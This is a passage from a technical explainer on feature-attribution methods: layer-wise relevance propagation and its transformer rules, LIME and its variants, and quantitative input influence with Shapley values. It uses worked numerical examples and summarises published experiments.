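Moving towards zero in a different direction gives a different rule. The unit in the table above, with inputs (1, 1) and weights 3 and −1, has many root points. Shrinking only the first input leads to the root point (1/3, 1) and relevances of 2 and 0. The nearest root point is (0.4, 1.2), which gives the squared-weights rule's relevances of 1.8 and 0.2. Starting from (0, 0) gives the basic rule's 3 and −1. All three expansions are exact, but the second input counts for the output in one, against it in another, and not at all in the third.

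Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory offers no principled way to choose between root points. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. They also prove that, in a deep network, expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region from which the root point can be chosen.

If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, each feature's score is its gradient times its distance from the root point. With a root point at zero, this is gradient times input again, so the derivation has no advantage over using gradients directly. If the root points move with the input, the scores also depend on that movement. The theory doesn't restrict the movement, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

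Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the usual rules respect the limits of the theory. They gave 1,000 random inputs to a small ReLU network with random weights and calculated the root points that each rule implies. Every rule produced some root points in a different linear region from the input. At some of these points, the network's output was the same as for the original input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. An untrained network is sufficient for this test because a single counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but the test does not show how large the resulting errors are in trained networks.

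Bach and colleagues proposed the basic and alpha-beta rules without this derivation, and stressed that LRP, unlike a Taylor expansion, needs no second point. But without the derivation, the case for any particular rule rests on how well it performs. Binder, who also worked on the original method, wrote with colleagues in 2025 that the reasons for LRP's good performance in tests remained insufficiently understood.

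In their own analysis, they write each layer's rule as a matrix of shares, in which the shares that one unit passes down add up to 1, and multiply the matrices together to get the attribution. For the alpha-beta rule, the limits on the scores depend on β and the number of layers but not on the size of the network's weights, whereas the comparable limits for slopes grow with the weights. If the output's relevance is set to 1 and β is 0, every score lies between 0 and 1.

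Someone who averages attributions over altered copies of an image, such as a tissue sample with its colours varied, can use these limits to work out how many copies guarantee a stable average. A stable average can still be inaccurate, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every network would be perfectly stable. Some LRP rules come close to doing this, producing almost the same pattern whatever a network's upper layers compute.

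### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. The rules above do not cover this, because they apply only to products in which one factor is a fixed weight.

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. Each token gets three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The layer compares token j's query with token i's key to produce a matching score Zji. A softmax turns token j's scores into attention weights Aji, which are positive and add up to 1. The output for token j is the weighted average of the values:

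Oj = Σi Aji · Vi

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of passing relevance through these steps. One of them, CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants. The layer is then linear in the values, so each value gets relevance in proportion to its contribution Aji · Vi. Queries, keys and attention weights get no relevance.

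Achtibat and colleagues objected that this ignores how the network decides where to attend. Their method, AttnLRP (2024), has three steps:

1. Divide the relevance of each contribution Aji · Vi equally between the attention weight and the value.
2. Pass the attention weights' relevance back through the softmax to the matching scores, using a first-order expansion: R(Zji) = Zji · (R(Aji) − Aji · Σk R(Ajk)).
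3. Divide the relevance of each matching score equally between the query and the key, in proportion to the products that make up the score.

Suppose a token attends to two others with matching scores of 1.1 and 0. The softmax gives them attention weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are 2 and 4, the output is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. CP-LRP splits a relevance of 2.5 between the two values as 1.5 and 1. AttnLRP gives the values 0.75 and 0.5, and gives the same amounts to their attention weights. Propagating relevance back through the softmax then gives the first matching score a relevance of about −0.21 and the second a relevance of 0.

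The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score would shift attention towards the token with the smaller value and so lower the output. CP-LRP cannot show this effect. But the softmax step received a relevance of 1.25 and passed on −0.21. You and colleagues describe these rules as conserving relevance locally, but the softmax rule, as they give it, does not do so in this example. The expansion's constant term absorbed the rest, as a bias would.

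Dividing relevance equally between two factors also violates implementation invariance. You et al. prove this with the function x1 · x2 · x3 at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If a network first multiplies x1 and x2, x3 receives a relevance of 12, and x1 and x2 receive 6 each. If it first multiplies x2 and x3, x1 receives 12 instead of 6.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
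| Equal division, (x1 · x2) · x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal division, x1 · (x2 · x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, zero baseline | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

With equal division, the scores add up to 24 but depend on the order of multiplication. Leave-one-out scores and gradient times input do not depend on the order, but each method's scores add up to three times the output. Integrated gradients avoids both problems here, but it requires choosing a baseline and computing slopes along a path.

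Some transformers use linear attention, which omits the softmax, so a programmer can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same predictions. You et al. trained a small network of this kind on handwritten digits and found that AttnLRP's scores differed between the two orders. In separate tests on a standard transformer, CP-LRP's scores agreed with leave-one-out scores better than AttnLRP's did.

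### Software and uses since 2025

LRP needs a rule for every step of a network's computation, which has made it harder to apply to new designs than backpropagation. Existing software usually attaches rules to whole modules, such as an attention layer. Lee and Millan Arias note that AttnLRP's software requires a modified copy of each model it supports. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, defines rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Most networks are different combinations of the same basic operations.

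The main difficulty is that deep-learning software does not store all the numbers LRP needs. For c = a + b, the slope with respect to each of a and b is always 1, so the software can compute the slopes without storing a and b. LRP needs both numbers to divide the relevance of c between them. When a number is missing, DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues down the network until it finds stored values from which to reconstruct the number. It then resumes the division.

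DynamicLRP, with rules for 47 types of operation, covered 99.92 per cent of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including speech-recognition models and Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. This coverage shows that the software can produce attributions for these models, but not that the attributions are right. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance between the two terms in proportion to their absolute values. Bach and colleagues had used this kind of split to show that conservation is not enough, because a term that lowers the result gets positive relevance whenever the result has positive relevance.

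Relevance can also guide a model while it produces an answer. Models that accept images or sound sometimes hallucinate, describing things that are not there. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP to compare the relevance of image or sound tokens with that of text tokens. They found that hallucinations often occurred when the image or sound had little relevance.

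Allouche and Keshet then tried to increase the relevance that goes to the image or sound. Before the model produces each token, their method makes small changes to the keys and values in its attention layers. A penalty discourages large changes to the model's predictions, and the method discards its changes to the keys and values after each token. They call the method LIME, but it is unrelated to the attribution method of that name.

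The method raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent on questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The best competing method reached 87.0. The share of the model's captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent. Recall of the objects that were present also fell, from 75.2 to 72 per cent, so some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects overall. That cannot be the whole explanation, because with a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinations fell from 25.6 to 21.2 per cent while recall rose slightly. The method needs a lot of computation because it has to optimise the keys and values again for every token.

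The results show that changing a model's internal values to increase the relevance of an image can make the model's answers more accurate. This is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, because using the relevance scores led to a measurable change in the model's behaviour. But Allouche and Keshet did not change the image, so their accuracy figures do not establish that a region with twice the relevance of another has twice the effect on the answer, or that removing the region would change the answer at all.

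## LIME and relevance as a weight in a simple local model

LIME alters the input many times, records the model's score for each version, and fits a much simpler model to the results, so it needs neither gradients nor access to a network's layers. This surrogate model only has to approximate the complex one near the input being explained, and its coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, but that a short one can still match the model's behaviour in a small neighbourhood around the input.

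### The algorithm

LIME explains a prediction in six steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text, these are words. In an image, they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In a table, they are ranges of values, such as an income between £20,000 and £30,000.
2. Switch parts off at random. A word disappears, a patch turns grey, or a column takes a value from a different range.
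3. Run the model on each altered input.
4. Give each altered input a sample weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the parts to the model's outputs, using only a few of them.
6. Report the coefficients of that sum.

Let z′ be a list of ones and zeros showing which parts are on, and z the altered input it stands for. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

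L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

The first term measures infidelity, the gap between the surrogate and the model:

L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, or bandwidth. With a small σ, only inputs very close to the original get much weight. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity if g uses more than K parts, so a user who chooses K = 10 sees at most ten. Because an exact search for the best K parts would take too long, they select the parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the selected parts' coefficients by least squares.

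### The case for LIME

LIME needs only the model's answers to queries, so it works for any model, including one that a company keeps on its own servers. It also has implementation invariance, apart from random variation in the samples. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the two networks for the loan decision different attributions, but LIME would give them the same one. Adding the same term to every raw class score also doesn't change LIME's explanation of a probability.

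Another advantage is that a user can check the surrogate. LIME already has the model's outputs for the altered inputs, so it can report how closely the surrogate reproduces them. The usual measure is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than a constant. Sensitivity analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation don't provide such a measure.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words per review to separate positive from negative product reviews. For both logistic regression and decision trees, LIME's explanations contained over 90 per cent of the words that the classifier used. Removing words greedily, one at a time, did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. The loan applicant's leave-one-out scores fail for the same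 reason. However, LIME's explanations also had room for ten words, so when a classifier used fewer, words that it ignored could fill the remaining places without lowering the result.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches off cannot explain the label, because the tone is in all of them. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it. The time needed for an explanation also depends on the model. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

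### How the neighbourhood changes the loan explanation

The loan applicant has all three features at 1, and turning a feature off sets it to 0. The surrogate is a constant plus a coefficient for each feature that is on. The postcode never changes the output, so its coefficient is 0 and we need only the four combinations of income and guarantor. The model outputs 1 for three of them and 0 when both are off.

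No such surrogate passes through all four points. With equal sample weights, the best fit is 1/4 + 1/2 · income + 1/2 · guarantor, which misses every point by 1/4. Other sample weights give other coefficients:

| Sample weight with none, one and both off | Coefficient of income and of guarantor | Surrogate's score for the applicant | Typical error (root mean square) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
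| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Every row uses the same model, applicant and baseline. The coefficients approach 0 as the weight of the both-off pattern vanishes relative to the weights of the one-off patterns.

Suppose the squared distance is the number of parts that are off, so each part that is off multiplies the sample weight by q = exp(−1/σ²). With many samples and no limit on the number of parts, a part's coefficient is the average effect of switching it on when each other part is independently off with probability q/(1 + q). Switching income on has an effect of 0 if there is a guarantor and 1 if there isn't, so its coefficient is q/(1 + q). This approaches 1/2 as the kernel widens. As the kernel narrows, the guarantor is almost always left in place, and LIME's coefficients approach leave-one-out scores, with the same misleading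 zeros.

The kernel width can also change the sign of a feature's coefficient. If a feature raises the output by 1 when a second feature is present and lowers it by 2 when the second is absent, its coefficient is positive for q below 1/2 and negative for q above 1/2. Each sign is correct for an average over some neighbourhood, so a reader needs to know which neighbourhood the user chose.

The last two columns of the table show that measures of fit also need careful interpretation. As the neighbourhood narrows, the typical error falls from 0.25 to 0.08, but R² also falls, from 0.67 to 0.17. The error shrinks because the output hardly varies among the samples that still have significant weight, and the surrogate captures a smaller share of the remaining variation.

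### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first mathematical analysis of LIME. They studied a simplified version for tabular data and applied it to a linear model, where the right answer is known. With enough samples, LIME's coefficient for each feature is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, and features that the model ignores get a coefficient of 0.

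However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the model f = 10x1 − 10x2, which ignores eight other features, LIME gave x1 and x2 coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equal in size. Changing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 reduced the coefficient of x2 to zero, but not that of x1. A user with that setting would wrongly conclude that the model ignores x2.

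Their second analysis, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), covers the software's default procedure, which has more steps. It divides each column into four ranges, or bins, with equal numbers of training cases. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each column and then draws a value from that bin. A part counts as "on" if the value falls in the same bin as the original. For a large bandwidth, the coefficient of feature j converges to

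(average output when feature j is in its original bin) − (average output when it is in another bin)

where the other features vary freely over all their bins. This measures causal dependence of the model, since LIME sets the inputs itself and draws each column independently of the rest. (The samples can therefore be combinations that never occur in the data.) But it is an average over the whole table, which is not very local. It also depends only on the bins, so two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation even if the model gives them different scores.

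Binning can hide a model's dependence on a feature. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, the model is linear in it, and the input lies just above 0. With four bins, the input's bin has an average value of 2.5 and the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin, which has an average of 0. The other four average −8, −4, 4 and 8, and their mean is also 0, so the coefficient is 0 however steep the slope. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a model with ten such features, moving from four bins to five put all ten coefficients near zero.

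The bandwidth cannot cause this for a linear model under the default procedure, because it drops out of the formula. It still matters for nonlinear models. In a model trained on wine data, the coefficient of one feature changed sign as the bandwidth varied. Garreau and von Luxburg also state that all coefficients go to 0 as the bandwidth shrinks, and their plots show this. That is hard to reconcile with their formula for linear models, which gives the same nonzero coefficients for every bandwidth. The coefficients in the plots more likely go to 0 because the software adds a small penalty on large coefficients by default. Their theory leaves out this penalty, but it dominates the fit once the sample weights are tiny.

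They recommend a large bandwidth for this reason, and consider the default, which grows with the square root of the number of features, satisfactory.

The analysis also shows that LIME coefficients are less sensitive than slopes to small changes in a model's output. If two models' outputs differ by at most a small amount at every input, their LIME coefficients differ by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. With three features and the default settings, adding a ripple of height 0.001, like the one Srinivas and Fleuret used to argue against slopes, changes the coefficients by less than 0.01.

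### Different answers for the same input

LIME draws its samples at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) distinguishes stability, the agreement between repeated explanations of one input, from regularity, the agreement between explanations of neighbouring inputs. Regularity can be low even when repeated runs agree, for instance when two similar applicants fall on either side of a bin's edge.

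LIME can need a very large number of samples to produce stable explanations of images. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME twice on the same photograph, with 16,384 samples each time but different random seeds. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 1 means they selected identical patches and 0 means they had no patches in common.

They traced the problem to the sample weights. The default kernel width for images is 0.25, so an image with one patch missing has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. If 10 of 20 patches are missing, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, so most samples are missing about half their patches and have almost no effect on the fit. With 20 patches, only about two in 100,000 samples are missing at most one, and a set of 16,384 will usually contain none. The penalty on large coefficients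 then dominates, and what is left of the explanation depends on which few samples happened to be closest to the original image. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but at this width it makes LIME less robust.

GLIME draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood and weights them all equally. It keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). Tan and colleagues prove that this version converges to the same explanation as LIME with exponentially fewer samples.

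Faster convergence does not make the target more informative. At a width of 0.25 with 20 patches, only about one sample in 440,000 would have any patch missing. The rest would be copies of the original photograph, which contain no information about the effect of any one patch. Explanations from such samples can agree almost perfectly, but a useful explanation requires a wider neighbourhood or a different kind of sample.

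Tan and colleagues point out that switching patches off moves an image a long way. On ImageNet photographs, the distance from the image to LIME's samples was about 0.7 times the length of the image's own vector of pixel values. Every sample also lies on the side of the baseline, the content that replaces the missing patches, so using blurred patches instead of grey ones can change the explanation. Their method, GLIME, can instead add small random noise to the image in all directions, which needs no baseline. With normally distributed noise, no sample weights and no penalty, this gives SmoothGrad, and as the noise shrinks it gives the plain slope. Other sample weights give an estimate of Shapley values. Much of the difference between these methods therefore comes from which altered inputs they consider and how much weight they give each one.

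### Surrogates that fit better

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants to improve LIME's fit, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list 14, including their own. Some change the samples, and others replace the weighted sum with a more flexible model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) presents HF-LIME, which does both. It draws samples from a ball around the input and uses multivariate adaptive regression splines to fit a curve made of straight pieces joined at bends.

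Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, which uses the same ball but keeps a linear surrogate. They used five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. HF-LIME's typical error was on average 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's and 32 per cent lower than LEMON's. LEMON's was 47 per cent lower than LIME's, so choosing better samples accounts for much of the gain. But LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME, 0.228 against 0.287, for a neural network trained on breast cancer data at LIME's default width.

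The comparison somewhat favours the two newer methods, because Shrestha and colleagues measured the error on samples from the kind of ball those methods train on. A larger difficulty is reducing a bent curve to one score per feature. HF-LIME adds up the coefficients of all the pieces that involve a feature, even those that are inactive at the input.

A perfect surrogate can still give a misleading attribution if the method for turning it into a score is poor. In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, with a ball wide enough to reach below 1, the spline can reproduce f exactly as the constant 1 plus one bent piece with a coefficient of −1. The feature's score would then be −1, although raising x never lowers the output.

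*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different weakness in LIME. If an input lies far from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to the other, the model may put all the samples around it in the same class. A surrogate can then classify every sample correctly even though its own boundary runs in the wrong direction. ABLE starts from points near the input and applies an adversarial attack to each, searching for the smallest change that flips the model's answer. A second attack flips the answer back. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a linear classifier to many such pairs.

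Across six datasets and three types of neural network, ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations and the best stability in 12. The baselines included LIME and GLIME.

This can be an improvement for the loan applicant. If the lender approves every score of at least 1/2, the boundary is the line where income plus guarantor equals 1/2. A surrogate fitted to that line gives the two features equal, nonzero coefficients and the postcode 0, although the applicant is on the flat part of the function. The attack would have to find the boundary by trial and error, because the function has no slope at her position. The coefficients describe the boundary closest to the applicant, which is useful if she wants to know what separates approval from refusal, but they do not measure how her score responds to small changes in her features.

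### Average fit and guarantees

A low average error guarantees nothing about the features an explanation selects. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) distinguish the fidelity error from what they call the relevance error. The fidelity error is the average squared gap between the surrogate and the model over inputs near x, which is roughly what LIME minimises. The relevance error concerns the conclusion a reader draws from the explanation. It measures how far the model's output differs from f(x) across inputs that the surrogate scores the same as x.

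For an explanation that only names features, the relevance error is the probability that the decision changes when those features stay fixed and the others vary. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan approval explained by an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30 per cent. If 2 per cent of the applicants who meet both conditions are refused, the relevance error is 0.02.

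Minimising this error directly is intractable for neural networks, but Koriche and colleagues prove that the fidelity error limits it. The surrogate must use at most k features and must reproduce the model's score for x exactly, a condition they call anchoring. Then

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−s))^k · fidelity error

where s measures how tightly the samples cluster around x. For five features and s = 2, the factor is about 1.9. For samples spread evenly over all inputs, s is 0 and the factor is 32, so a good average fit would promise little.

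LIME does not satisfy the anchoring condition. In the loan example with equal sample weights, its surrogate gives the applicant a score of 1.25 when her actual score is 1. In experiments, Koriche and colleagues found that LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their two algorithms, which they attribute to LIME not having to meet the anchoring condition. Their algorithms consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME.

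However, an explanation can satisfy this guarantee with a relevance error of zero and still omit a feature on which the model's output causally depends. In the loan model, fixing income at 1 fixes the score at 1, so an explanation that consists of income alone has zero error. The same is true of an explanation that consists of the guarantor alone, although the model uses both features.

### Text and language models

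*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives LIME's coefficients for words, using an approximation for large bandwidths. In its experiments with linear models, the predicted coefficients matched the software's output well but became doubtful at small bandwidths. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reaches a similar result for superpixels. With a large bandwidth, a superpixel gets a large positive coefficient if the model's output is much higher, on average, when that superpixel is present.

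*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) extends the theory to a text classifier with an attention layer. Under a restrictive assumption about the document's length, each word's LIME coefficient is approximately a constant plus a multiple of its attention weight. Five runs of the software with default settings closely matched this prediction. The formula also shows that LIME's coefficients are quite different from the model's slopes.

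LIME explains a numerical output, so applying it to a model that writes text also requires choosing a number to represent the passage. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) uses the probability that the model assigns to the answer it has already given. It removes random selections of sentences from the documents supplied with the question, records how this probability changes, and fits a sparse linear surrogate to its log-odds. The coefficients indicate which sentences the answer relied on.

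Each query takes a lot of computation because the language model has to process the shortened documents again, so a sparse surrogate helps by needing fewer queries. The user must have access to the model's probabilities as well as its text. Redundant sources cause the same problem as in the loan applicant example. If two documents state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, removing one barely changes the answer's probability. ContextCite samples all selections with equal probability, so it often removes both documents at once and can give each some of the credit. A surrogate fitted only to small deletions would give both documents a coefficient near zero, so a reader checking the answer's sources would find none.

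## Quantitative input influence and relevance as the effect of replacing an input

Quantitative input influence (QII) replaces an input with a randomly chosen value and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Like LIME, it only requires running the model on altered inputs, but it uses the changes directly as the measure of influence instead of fitting a surrogate model. Datta and colleagues designed it for transparency reports, in which a bank or a police force would explain its automated decisions to regulators and to the people affected.

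### The quantity of interest and the random replacement

The user first chooses a quantity of interest, the number whose dependence on the inputs she wants to understand. It could be the probability that a model approves a particular applicant, the share of women it approves, or the gap between its approval rates for women and men.

Let Q(X) be this quantity for the real inputs, and Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ) the same quantity after a random value Uᵢ has replaced feature i. The difference is the feature's unary influence:

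ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

The random value comes from the feature's own distribution in the data and is independent of the person's other features. An analyst can copy the value from the record of someone chosen at random and leave the other fields unchanged. To explain one applicant's score, she does this many times and subtracts the average of the new scores from the actual score. The baseline is therefore a distribution of values, and the influence measures the model's causal dependence on the feature, averaged over that distribution.

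For yes-or-no decisions, a variant gives the probability that replacing the feature's value at random would flip the decision. Averaging this probability over everyone in the data gives a global measure of the feature's importance.

In the moving-company example, where gender and lifting ability are correlated, suppose the model approves 20 per cent of women. If an analyst replaces the gender in every woman's record with a random value, the approval rate stays the same, so gender has no influence on it. If she randomises lifting ability instead, the rate rises by 20 per cent. The formula gives lifting ability a negative influence because women's actual lifting abilities lower their approval rate. Replacing inputs independently can separate the effects of the two inputs, but it also produces combinations of features that may never occur in reality, and researchers dispute whether a model's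 outputs for such cases should count.

### Inputs that matter only together

Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the adult dataset of US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, every input had zero influence, meaning that replacing any single field with any other value left the prediction unchanged.

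They use a classifier that accepts only people who are both old and rich to illustrate the problem. Someone young and poor would still be rejected if only one of those features changed. The loan applicant is in the opposite situation, since either income or a guarantor is enough for approval.

The remedy is to replace several inputs at once. The influence of a set of features S is

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ)

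where the new values for S all come from the same randomly chosen record. This preserves the correlations within the set but breaks those between the set and the other features. For a single applicant, Q(X₋ₛUₛ) is an interventional value, the expected output when some features are fixed and the rest are drawn independently of them.

In the lender's data, income and guarantor are independent coin flips and the postcode always equals income. For the applicant with all three features at 1, the results are:

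| Features replaced | Average output | Influence of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode | 1 | 0 |
| Income and postcode | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor and postcode | 1 | 0 |
| Income and guarantor | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| All three | 3/4 | 1/4 |

An applicant who wants one number per feature needs a way to divide the 1/4. The marginal influence of feature i on a set S is the amount it adds when it joins the set:

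ι(i, S) = ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S)

Income adds nothing to the empty set but 1/4 to the set that contains the guarantor, so its marginal influence depends on which features the analyst has already replaced.

### The Shapley value

Datta and colleagues average over all the possibilities. Imagine replacing the features one at a time in a random order and recording how much each one adds. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all n! orders of the n features:

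φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ ι(i, features that come before i)

Income adds 1/4 in the half of all orders where the guarantor comes before it and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 1/8. The guarantor also gets 1/8. The postcode always equals income in the data, but it gets 0 because replacing it never changes the output. These scores meet the requirements that followed from the loan formula.

Integrated gradients gave income and the guarantor 1/2 each because it used a baseline of zero. QII can also use a fixed baseline. If it replaces each missing feature with zero instead of a random value, replacing both income and the guarantor lowers the output by 1, and their Shapley values are also 1/2.

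Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. He proved that it is the only rule with four properties, which Datta and colleagues translate into statements about features:

- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the influence of all the features together.
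- **Additivity:** if one adds two influence functions, the scores for the sum are the sums of the scores.

For a single applicant, efficiency is the same as completeness, because the scores add up to her output minus the average output in the data. In the variant that counts flipped decisions, the scores add up to the share of people who get a different decision from hers, so the total is small when nearly everyone gets the same decision as she does.

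Datta and colleagues doubt that additivity makes sense for features, because it would imply that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies the influences by the same constant. This does not seem a serious fault, since rewriting a probability as a percentage has that effect, and efficiency already requires the total to change in proportion. They prefer a proof by Peyton Young (1985), which replaces the dummy property and additivity with strong monotonicity. This property requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one situation as in another, its score must be at least as high in the first. For example, if an applicant's gender had a consistently larger effect in one of her two loan reports, she would expect its score there to be at least as high as in the other. The choice affects only the justification, since both sets of properties lead to the same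 scores.

SHAP, a related method, also reports Shapley values. Averaging over all sets with equal weight, instead of over all orders, gives the Banzhaf index, another measure from the study of voting power. Suppose the postcode also counted, so that any one of three independent coin-flip features earned the full score. An applicant with all three would have a total influence of 1/8 to divide. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/24, whereas the Banzhaf index gives each 1/32, leaving a quarter of the total unassigned. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues) introduced an earlier measure that was also based on axioms but did not account for how common different inputs are in the data.

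An input can have a negative Shapley value even when changing it would not raise the score. Suppose an applicant has a sufficient income and no guarantor. Replacing her income with a random person's lowers the average output from 1 to 1/2, and replacing the guarantor input as well raises it to 3/4. Income gets a Shapley value of 3/8 and the guarantor gets −1/8. Lacking a guarantor counts against her because a random person's value would on average be better. Finding one would not raise her score, though, because it is already at the maximum.

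### Classifiers with and without gender

Datta and colleagues compared influence with correlation by training each classifier twice, once with gender as an input and once without. They used the adult data and a second dataset, which they call arrests, from a long-running survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984. On the arrests data, the classifier used features such as race, gender and history of drug use to predict whether a person had ever been arrested.

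| Data and classifier | Correlation of output with gender: gender included | Gender left out | Influence of gender: gender included | Gender left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Adult, decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Adult, random forest | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0 |
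| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Arrests, decision tree | 0.262 | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Arrests, random forest | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.109 | 0 |

The correlation hardly changed when gender was removed from the inputs, and in two cases it rose. The correlation therefore cannot show whether a classifier uses gender as an input. The zeros in the last column follow from the definition, so they do not test the method. The nearly unchanged correlation is more informative, because it shows that the other inputs carried enough information about gender to maintain it.

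A simulation with built-in discrimination is a better test. Datta and colleagues assigned random ZIP codes to the people in the data, then gave every member of a protected group a negative decision in a growing fraction of those codes. On the adult data, the influence of gender rose almost in proportion to that fraction, while the influence of marital status fell.

### The gap between the sexes

Datta and colleagues used the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions as the quantity of interest to find out which inputs produced unequal outcomes. Replacing marital status with random values narrowed the gap by 0.09, while replacing sex itself narrowed it by only 0.07. Replacing relationship, a field with values such as "husband", "wife" and "own child", widened the gap by 0.09.

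The paper's chart and formula use opposite signs. The chart shows the change in the gap after the replacement, which is −0.09 for marital status, while the formula subtracts in the other order and would give +0.09. Either way, the classifier's use of marital status widened the gap and its use of relationship narrowed it. On the arrests data, replacing drug history widened the gap between races by 0.08, so a feature correlated with race can still reduce racial disparity.

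Datta and colleagues conclude that a classifier that did not use inputs such as marital status would be fairer. Their measurement doesn't establish this, because it scrambles an input in a classifier that has already been trained, and a classifier trained without that input could learn to use others in its place. In their own results on gender, replacing sex narrowed the gap by 0.07, but classifiers retrained without gender were about as strongly correlated with it as before.

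### A personal report and its cost

In one of the personal reports, a decision forest classified Mr. X, a 23-year-old man, as having a low income, although he had capital gains of more than $14,000 and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. According to the Shapley values, the inputs that counted most against him were his marital status (never married), relationship status and education, rather than his ethnicity or country of origin, which he might suspect because he was born in Vietnam. In another report, a classifier predicted that a Black man with no history of drug use or smoking had been arrested, and race was among the most influential inputs.

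Calculating such reports exactly is slow. Mr. X's record has 13 features, which form 8,192 possible sets, and each set needs an average over many replacements. Datta and colleagues therefore estimate the values by random sampling. They calculate that 37,000 samples keep the error of an influence estimate below 0.01 with a probability of at least 95 per cent, however large the dataset is. One report took 6.85 seconds for logistic regression, 9.3 seconds for a decision forest, and 2,522 seconds (about 42 minutes) for a support vector machine, which is slow to run.

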